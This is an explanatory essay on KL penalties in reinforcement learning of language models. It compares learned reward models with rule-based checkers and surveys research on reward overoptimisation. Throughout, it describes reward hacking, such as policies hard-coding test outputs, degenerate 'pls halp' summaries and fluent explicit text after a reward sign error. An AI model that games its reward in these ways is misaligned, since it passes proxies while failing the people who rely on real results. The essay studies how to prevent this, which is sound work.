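# KL penalties and reward hacking: training language models on learned rewards and on rule-based rewards

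## Rewards, reference models and the KL penalty

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then to imitate written examples of good answers. After that, it often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so some bad answers score well. When training makes such answers more common, it is called reward hacking.

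The KL penalty is one of the oldest guards against reward hacking. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the score an amount that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from the reference model's. This amount is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers usually apply the penalty when the score comes from a learned model of human preferences, but many have weakened or dropped it when the score comes from a fixed rule, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Researchers disagree about whether doing so has any downside.

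### How a score changes a model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A model in training therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

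Each training step samples several responses from the policy for each prompt in a batch, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy. Training never shows the model a correct answer. It can only reweight responses that the policy already produces occasionally, and this applies equally to good responses and to bad ones that score highly.

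The training algorithm needs a baseline to judge whether a response is better than average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early work on human preferences, trains a second network to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computation and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for the two successes and −1 for the two failures. These numbers, called advantages, determine whether training raises or lowers each response's probability, and how strongly. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that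 prompt.

### Two sources of reward

The first kind of reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. To build one, developers show people, or another AI system, two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then fit the network with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

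Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If r(A) is higher than r(B) by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and that training raises the probability the formula gives to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Reinforcement learning on such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

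The second kind is a rule-based reward, a score that a fixed program computes. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of the primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the response against unit tests, which are small checks with known inputs and outputs, and returns 1 if all of them pass. Some developers give partial credit for each test passed. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

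Whether the score comes from a reward model or from rules, it is a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. A reward model may score long, flattering answers highly because such answers were rated highly in its training data. A program may pass a test suite because it hard-codes the expected outputs, without solving the problem. Both responses are exploits, meaning that they score well on the proxy reward but poorly on the true reward.

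### The penalised objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

or, in words, the average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Two nats mean that a typical response from the policy is about seven times likelier under the policy than under the reference (e² ≈ 7.4). Because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the divergence adds up too: a drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

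The effect of a KL penalty depends on the direction of the divergence. The "reverse" divergence, KL(π‖ref), heavily penalises responses that are likely under the policy but very unlikely under the reference model. It adds only a small penalty when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model produces. The "forward" divergence, KL(ref‖π), does the opposite because it averages over the reference model's responses.

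The penalised objective is then to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Collect everything under one sum:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z makes the results add up to one:

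π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It is the reference distribution with probability shifted towards high-scoring responses, and Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. If the reference gives a response zero probability, π* does too, whatever the response's reward.

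Take a prompt with just three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Second | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Third | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the policy still writes all three responses regularly. At β = 0.25 they are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the policy writes the third response almost every time. Removing the penalty altogether would raise the KL divergence to only 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten, because the reference model already wrote the third response a tenth of the time. The weaker penalty is better if the third response is the best answer, but if that response is an exploit, the weaker penalty turns a rare fault into the policy's normal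 behaviour. The formula doesn't include the true reward, so it produces the same policy in both cases.

### What counts as weak

In current practice, a β of about 0.05 is a small but ordinary penalty, and 0.001 is close to none. At the optimum, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 485 million at β = 0.05, and a number with more than 400 digits at β = 0.001. If the reward is pass or fail, this factor favors passing responses over failing ones but doesn't change the proportions among the passing ones. Real training stops far short of such an optimum, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β.

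That is one reason to watch the divergence itself. Lambert recounts in the lecture that the first team to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, in effect a KL budget. A controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended up at about the same distance from the reference model. Developers have since gone back to a small constant β or dropped the penalty.

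### Clipping is a different restraint

PPO and GRPO also limit policy changes through clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Both algorithms may take several update steps on one batch of responses, and clipping keeps those steps from pushing the model too far. For each token, the software computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. With a typical clipping setting of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

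Clipping doesn't limit the policy's total drift, because each new batch is sampled from the updated policy and the ratios start again from 1. If each of thirteen batches raises a token's probability by a fifth, the probability rises more than tenfold without any step exceeding the limit. A KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so it continues to penalize that tenfold rise for as long as the rise lasts.

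Clipping often has no effect. Lambert points out that many developers take only one update step per batch, so the current policy is still identical to the sampling policy when the update is computed, and there is nothing to clip. Practice varies even among the open Tülu 3 models, which were trained with four passes over each batch at the two smaller sizes and one at the largest. A recipe that uses clipping but sets β = 0 has no explicit anchor to the starting model.

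### Why one β is not another

Comparing β values from different papers does not show which paper kept its model closest to the reference model.

The most obvious problem is that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the rewards in the three-response example by four while keeping β = 1 gives exactly the optimum in the β = 0.25 column. A reward model's unit comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, while the 1 that a rule gives for a correct answer is a convention, so β = 0.05 doesn't mean the same thing for both. GRPO complicates this by dividing the rewards, but not the penalty, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.04. On a question that the policy gets right half the time, the division doubles the reward, so 0.04 works like 0.02 on the original scale. On a question it gets right once in a hundred tries, 0.04 works like 0.004.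 The later GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the same company, subtracts the group's mean but skips the division, so the same β would penalize more strongly on both questions.

The strength of the KL penalty also depends on how an implementation handles response length. The closed-form optimum uses the divergence of the whole response. An implementation that averaged the penalty over tokens but did not divide the reward by length would effectively divide β by the length, so a β of 0.05 would become 0.00005 on a thousand-token response. Shao and colleagues' objective divides both terms by length, which preserves their balance within a response but gives each token in a long response less weight. The same paper also tests a version in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. After each of these reference resets, the penalty applies only to drift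 since that reset.

The least visible difference lies in how the software estimates the divergence. It cannot sum over every possible response, so it works from the sampled ones. Let δ be the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its policy probability. Three estimators are in common use:

- k1 = −log δ
- k2 = ½ (log δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

Averaged over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 both give the true divergence, and k3 is also never negative. k2 is biased. For the β = 1 policy in the example, its average is 0.35 nats, while the true divergence is 0.30 nats.

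Training, though, uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the penalty can have a bad gradient. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a constant, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which is differentiated. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight that each choice puts on raising or lowering a sampled response's log-probability. The correct weight is log(π/ref). Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly that, and so does putting k2 in the loss, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Putting k1 in the loss gives every response a weight of 1, regardless of its probability under the reference model. Because probabilities must sum to one, the effects of these equal weights cancel on average, leaving only noise. The team confirmed this on a 1.5-billion-parameter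 maths model, where the run with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from a run with no penalty, even at the nominally large value of β = 0.5.

GRPO originally put k3 in the loss, which gives a weight of 1 − δ. This is almost the same as the correct weight when the policy is near the reference, but the two diverge when the policy is far from it, as they do for the β = 0.25 policy from the example.

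| Response | Reference | Policy | Correct weight | Weight from k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.002 | −5.8 | −314 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.8 | −4.8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

A positive weight means that the penalty pushes the response's probability down. For the third response, which the policy has come to favour, k3's weight is less than half what it should be and can never exceed 1, however strongly the policy favours that response. If that response is an exploit, the penalty does too little to restrain it. The first response now turns up only about once in 500 samples, but its weight is enormous, so the policy gets rare, very large updates. On average, k3's updates follow the gradient of the forward divergence, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives, so they lead to a different optimum. Treating each response as a single token, I get probabilities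 of roughly 0.07, 0.07 and 0.85 at β = 0.25, whereas the intended objective gives 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how training is affected by the choice of KL estimator, its placement in the reward or the loss, and the penalty coefficient β. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition maths problems with a rule-based reward. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β above zero. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at several settings. Training was stable only with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, performed better. With β = 0.05 in both runs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% on a maths test with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college biology, which it had not trained on,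 it scored 64.7% and 52.5%. For the other model, the gap was wider in maths than in the sciences, so the size of the biology result may not carry over.

Published recipes use different KL estimators and do not always point this out. Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, uses k2, while DeepSeekMath uses k3, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

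DeepSeek changed its own method in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The new version multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the sample. The ratio corrects for the age of the sample, and it also repairs the gradient. When the software differentiates the product, the ratio contributes an extra weight equal to k3 itself, and the two parts add up to

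(δ − 1 − log δ) + (1 − δ) = −log δ

which is the correct weight, log(π/ref). The term that produced the −314 cancels. The company's engineers blamed that term for noisy updates that degraded the model's samples and destabilised training. Shah and colleagues add a qualification: a correction of this type is exact for the divergence at each token, and they leave open how to get an unbiased gradient for whole responses when the samples come from an older policy.

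## The case for a firm penalty when the reward is learned

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and most of the responses in that set come from the reference model or from models close to it. The case for a firm KL penalty in RLHF starts there:

1. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data.
2. Training the policy to raise its score moves it towards responses unlike that data.
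3. The highest-scoring responses it finds there are often ones that the reward model overrates.
4. Training should therefore limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Overrated responses can be a problem even if the reward model is rarely wrong. Suppose the reference model produces a certain bad response once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it five points above everything else. A developer who reads a few dozen samples probably won't see it. Under the closed-form optimum from the previous section, the policy produces the bad response 13% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.5.

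The conclusion also assumes that the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, and that KL divergence is a good measure of how far the policy has moved from the region where the reward model is accurate.

### The penalty in early RLHF

The argument dates from the first work to apply RLHF to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. They took the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue, and gave three reasons for it. The constraint keeps the policy's responses varied, and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition,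 because people judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

To show what happens without a penalty, the team used a simpler learned reward, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews that scores how positive a text sounds. The unpenalised policy continued different passages with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The team then replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness. The policy produced more varied gibberish with about the same score, because the bonus encouraged variety but did not pull the policy towards natural text.

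For some experiments the team used the controller described in the previous section, which adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target. Its rule was:

e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. With a target of 10, a measured divergence of 11 nats gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%. At 15 nats the raw error is 0.5, the cutoff reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in 35 updates. This design fits the argument better than a constant β, since the argument is about distance, which β controls only indirectly.

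Lambert recounts that the original version of PPO had a cruder controller that doubled or halved β. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* is a ready-made version of the 2019 design. But the developers of TRL, a widely used training library, deleted their controller in a rewrite, and Lambert notes that another code base, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Ziegler and colleagues report some failures that no KL penalty could have prevented. In one case, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward while the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, and fluently. In summarisation, the policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people,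 perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check and usually accurate. The error was in the labellers' judgements, and the reward model had learned it correctly.

### What overoptimisation looks like

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, used human judgements to test how far a policy could safely be optimised. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained a series of policies against one early reward model, varying the strength of the penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by the people who had posted. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted more improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people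 preferred.

The worst policy had drifted 250 nats from the reference model. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was around 150 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. For a post about a landlord who would not fix a fridge that had been broken for a month, the policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended in "pls halp". The published examples from this policy nearly all follow the same template, whether the post is about gymnastics, a roommate or unemployment. They still convey the rough gist of each post, so the policy could still summarise, but it did so in a style that the reward model scored too highly.

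The team's tests of their reward models suggest a possible source of such a style. They took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger reward model did so only a quarter of the time. Both also underrated edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Since most of the training posts did ask for advice, rewarding a plea at the end would have been reasonable within that data. The overoptimised policy was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and its "pls halp" may be an extreme form of the same bias.

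A policy still does not have to stay extremely close to its starting point. With one reward model, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 3.8 nats from the reference at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at β = 0.07 and 19.0 nats at β = 0.05. Halving β increased the distance fivefold. The team's final policies used β = 0.05 and ended at 14 nats for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

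At that distance there was little sign that the reward model had become unreliable. It agreed with labellers on 70% of comparisons between summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter reference model, and on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the trained policy. Agreement among the labellers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the trained policy's summaries were probably just harder to tell apart. The evidence from Stiennon and colleagues therefore supports a limit on distance, though a fairly generous one for their task.

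Some later developers used a similar cutoff. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, a 2024 paper on controlling writing style, discarded every run whose final KL divergence from the original model exceeded 20 nats, because the team had seen repetitive reward hacking at larger values. This is one project's rule of thumb, and the right cutoff depends on the task and the length of the responses.

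### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping the whole curve many times, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout. They set the KL penalty to zero except in one experiment on the penalty itself.

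They optimised with both PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

The paper shows this process on a small scale with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions don't follow a clean trend, however. Among 30,000 responses, the highest proxy score went to an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is a convenient substitute for human judgement,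 but it also makes mistakes.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell along a smooth curve. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R(d) for the gain in gold score. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d · (α − γ log d)

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The paper writes β for the second constant, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty, so γ replaces it here. For best-of-n sampling the fitted curve was d · (α − γd), with its own constants. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

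The peak follows from setting the slope to zero. The derivative of R is α − γ log d − γ, so at the peak log d = α/γ − 1, and

KL at the peak = e^(2(α/γ − 1))

If α/γ were 3, true reward would peak at about 55 nats. The gain over the initial policy would vanish when log d = α/γ, at about 403 nats. The second KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times the first, whatever the constants. The location of the peak is very sensitive to the ratio. Raising it from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from 55 to about 100 nats, so a developer would need precise estimates of both constants to choose a KL budget from the formula.

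As the proxy grew, α stayed roughly constant and γ fell smoothly, so larger reward models allowed the policy to diverge further before its true reward declined. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

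Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise would not produce the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing responses with high proxy scores selects equally for good responses and lucky errors. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, half a point of true reward, so true reward never falls. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one with heavier tails or one that gets worse as the policy moves. They think the second is the main cause. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping. The argument for a firm penalty relies on this mechanism, although the experiments measured its presumed result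 and did not isolate the mechanism itself.

### A penalty or an earlier stop

One experiment in the same paper weakens the case for the penalty. It varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no better gold score. Stronger penalties made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, and the gold score settled too. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as ending an unpenalised run early.

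The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty therefore pushes training to gain as much proxy reward as possible per nat of divergence, including reward from the proxy's errors.

In this experiment, true reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. This leaves the claim about distance intact but undermines the idea that the penalty yields more true reward at a given distance. The penalty still has a practical advantage, because a run with a strong enough penalty levels off by itself, while someone has to stop an unpenalised run at the right moment. But choosing the right β is no easier than choosing that moment, since the proxy score keeps rising past the peak in true reward in either case. Developers need some independent measure of quality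 for both.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they mostly used the default values for PPO. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update slows the drift from the initial policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they did not know why. The different effects of KL estimators, described earlier, are another reason not to generalise from one implementation. A later section covers more recent runs with and without the penalty.

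### Moving the reward model along with the policy

If the policy leaves the region where the reward model is accurate, developers can also extend that region by sampling responses from the partly trained policy, having people compare them, and retraining the reward model on those comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation policies with two methods, using 60,000 labels each time. In one, the reward model saw only responses from the original model. In the other, they collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model repeatedly. Labellers preferred the second method's summaries about two thirds of the time. In the simpler style tasks, the two methods did equally well. The team cautioned that results varied considerably between training runs. Continuous collection also made software errors and careless labelling harder to catch, and Stiennon and colleagues later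 switched to collecting labels in large batches.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what retraining could be worth. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

R(d) = d · (α − γ log d + γ log k)

The extra term, γ d log k, grows with the number of stages. Under this formula the peak moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original divergence, so four stages would raise it from 55 nats to about 870. That is surely too optimistic, and they expected the formula to break down when the stages became very short, but did not test it. Still, the formula shows that the argument for a firm penalty depends on the reward model staying fixed. A developer who keeps collecting fresh comparisons has less reason to hold the policy near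 its original starting point.

### How much distance the data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model of the problem. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. A prompt makes some of them relevant, and the developer has comparisons between certain pairs. No policy can then gain more than

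σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

in average true reward over the reference model. The symbols mean the following:

- σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses.
- K is the KL budget in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
- p is the fraction of all responses in the pool that are relevant to a given prompt.

The minimum appears because the gain is subject to two separate limits and cannot exceed the lower one. One limit comes from the budget. By a standard inequality from information theory, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and choosing the t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2K).

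The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other responses, so choosing among them yields no gain on average. Even a perfect ranking of the compared responses can only find the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

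Take 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01. Then 2pM is 2,000, and log(2,001) is 7.6 nats.

| Comparisons | KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 20 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.5σ |

With 100,000 preference comparisons, raising the KL budget from 5 to 7.6 nats raises the ceiling, but raising it further to 20 nats does not. The useful budget grows slowly with more data. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats, so a million comparisons support a budget of 9.9 nats.

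The formula is a ceiling, and it does not predict that true reward will fall once the budget passes the useful amount. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can bring the gain within a constant factor of σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). In the example, that logarithm is 1.5 nats, far below the 7.6 in the ceiling. The two values are much closer when the dataset is very large, but at this size the theory leaves a wide range of sensible budgets. A developer would also have trouble measuring p, which is a stylised quantity.

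They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when they replaced best-of-n sampling with the reward-tilted formula from the previous section, applied to the sampled responses. It also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly weaker.

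The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore good. The evidence for the square root is weaker, since log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two forms. The square root predicted better with the larger proxies and clean labels. All these fits are for the height of the peak. The paper reports no such fit for the KL divergence at which the peak occurs, so the advice to let the budget grow with log(pM) rests mainly on the theory.

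The experiments also trained no policies, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect reward. For their 2020 summarisation models, Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons, so the formula would give a useful budget of 11.8 nats even with p = 1. Yet their final policies ended at 14 and 18 nats, and people liked the results. A developer who collects more preference data can reasonably try a higher KL target, but still has to find the right one by training policies at several distances and having people judge them.

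## The case for removing the penalty when rules give the reward

The argument for a firm KL penalty starts from the fact that a reward model is trained on limited data. An answer checker has no training data, and many developers who train on rule-based rewards have concluded that they don't need the penalty.

Two papers argued for removing the KL penalty within a week of each other in March 2025. Both followed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned long step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning without first imitating written answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described rule-based checks as "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift", meaning the concern that a reward model becomes inaccurate once responses stop resembling its training data. *DAPO* (2025), by a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty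 as "not necessary" because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point.

Together with later reports from developers, these papers give four separate reasons:

1. A rule is as accurate on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones.
2. Long reasoning requires a policy far from the starting model.
3. The penalty slows learning.
4. Training without a reference model takes less memory and computation.

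Saving memory requires β to be exactly zero, because computing even a tiny penalty requires the reference model's probabilities. A small enough β would still allow long reasoning and fast learning.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

If the answer to a maths problem is 77, a checker returns 1 for any response whose final answer is 77, however unlikely the reference model was to write that response. The argument for a firm penalty starts from the premise that the reward is most accurate near the reference model. Liu and colleagues are right that this premise does not hold for a rule-based checker.

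Their point shows that a rule's score for a given response doesn't depend on the policy, but not that the score is correct. A test suite that accepts hard-coded outputs will accept them throughout training. If the policy starts writing them more often, the share of wrong scores can rise even though the rule stays the same.

A reward model tends to make more errors on unfamiliar responses, so distance from the reference model is a rough warning of those errors. A rule, however, can give the wrong reward to any response, including those the reference model already writes.

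To make the verdicts more accurate, the DAPO team had a language model rewrite problems to have whole-number answers, because programs that compare mathematical formulas make mistakes. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This makes the answer easy to read but checks only the sum. If the correct answer were (1 + √5)/2, the sum would be 8, and a response that arrived at (2 + √3)/3 would also pass because it gives the same sum.

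Some developers also drop the penalty where the reward isn't strictly a rule. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes reinforcement learning on maths, science, code and problems that require tools. Either a model judge or another evaluation system determines whether a response passes, depending on the domain and the source of the problem. A model judge that returns only 0 or 1 is still a neural network and may be less reliable on text unlike its training data, so the argument about distributional shift applies to it much as it does to a reward model.

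### How far long reasoning has to move

The DAPO team states that the policy can diverge a long way from the initial model during training, but neither this statement nor their experiments show whether the divergence helps. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Their initial GRPO run scored 30%, and five changes to the training raised this to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same base model. The result shows that a strong reasoning model can be trained without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty isn't one of the five changes, so the experiments don't measure how much its removal contributed.

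Response length provides a better argument. Suppose the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token.

| Response | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 50 tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.025 |
| Reasoning of 10,000 tokens | 100 nats | 5 |

A correct answer earns 1 point. The penalty on the summary is negligible by comparison, but the penalty on the long response is five times the reward. The DAPO team allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, so a β taken from work on summaries could easily have stopped their model from learning. This is a reason to reduce β as responses get longer, or to set a KL budget per token, but not to set β to zero.

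A model may also move much further from the reference model than it needs to. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries. A policy that writes only those correct responses, in the same proportions as before, is log 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the reference, however long the responses are. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35 points, and the policy gains almost a full point of reward.

Training rarely finds a policy that earns its reward with as little drift from the starting model as possible. Gao and colleagues found that, with learned reward models, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Much of the drift in a long reasoning run could likewise earn no reward. Critics of the penalty can regard this extra drift as harmless, but its defenders can reply that the penalty should prevent it.

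Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a model needs to change less than it seems to when it learns to reason. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. They also traced part of the growth in response length to a flaw in GRPO, which divides the loss on each response by the response's length. Each token of a wrong answer with 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a wrong answer with 1,000, which encourages the policy to make its wrong answers longer. Their revised algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

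The prompt format also affects how well a base model scores before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five maths benchmarks when given the bare question, but 0.0% when the question was wrapped in the template used for R1-Zero. A training run that starts from the wrong template has to move the policy some distance just to recover abilities the model already had.

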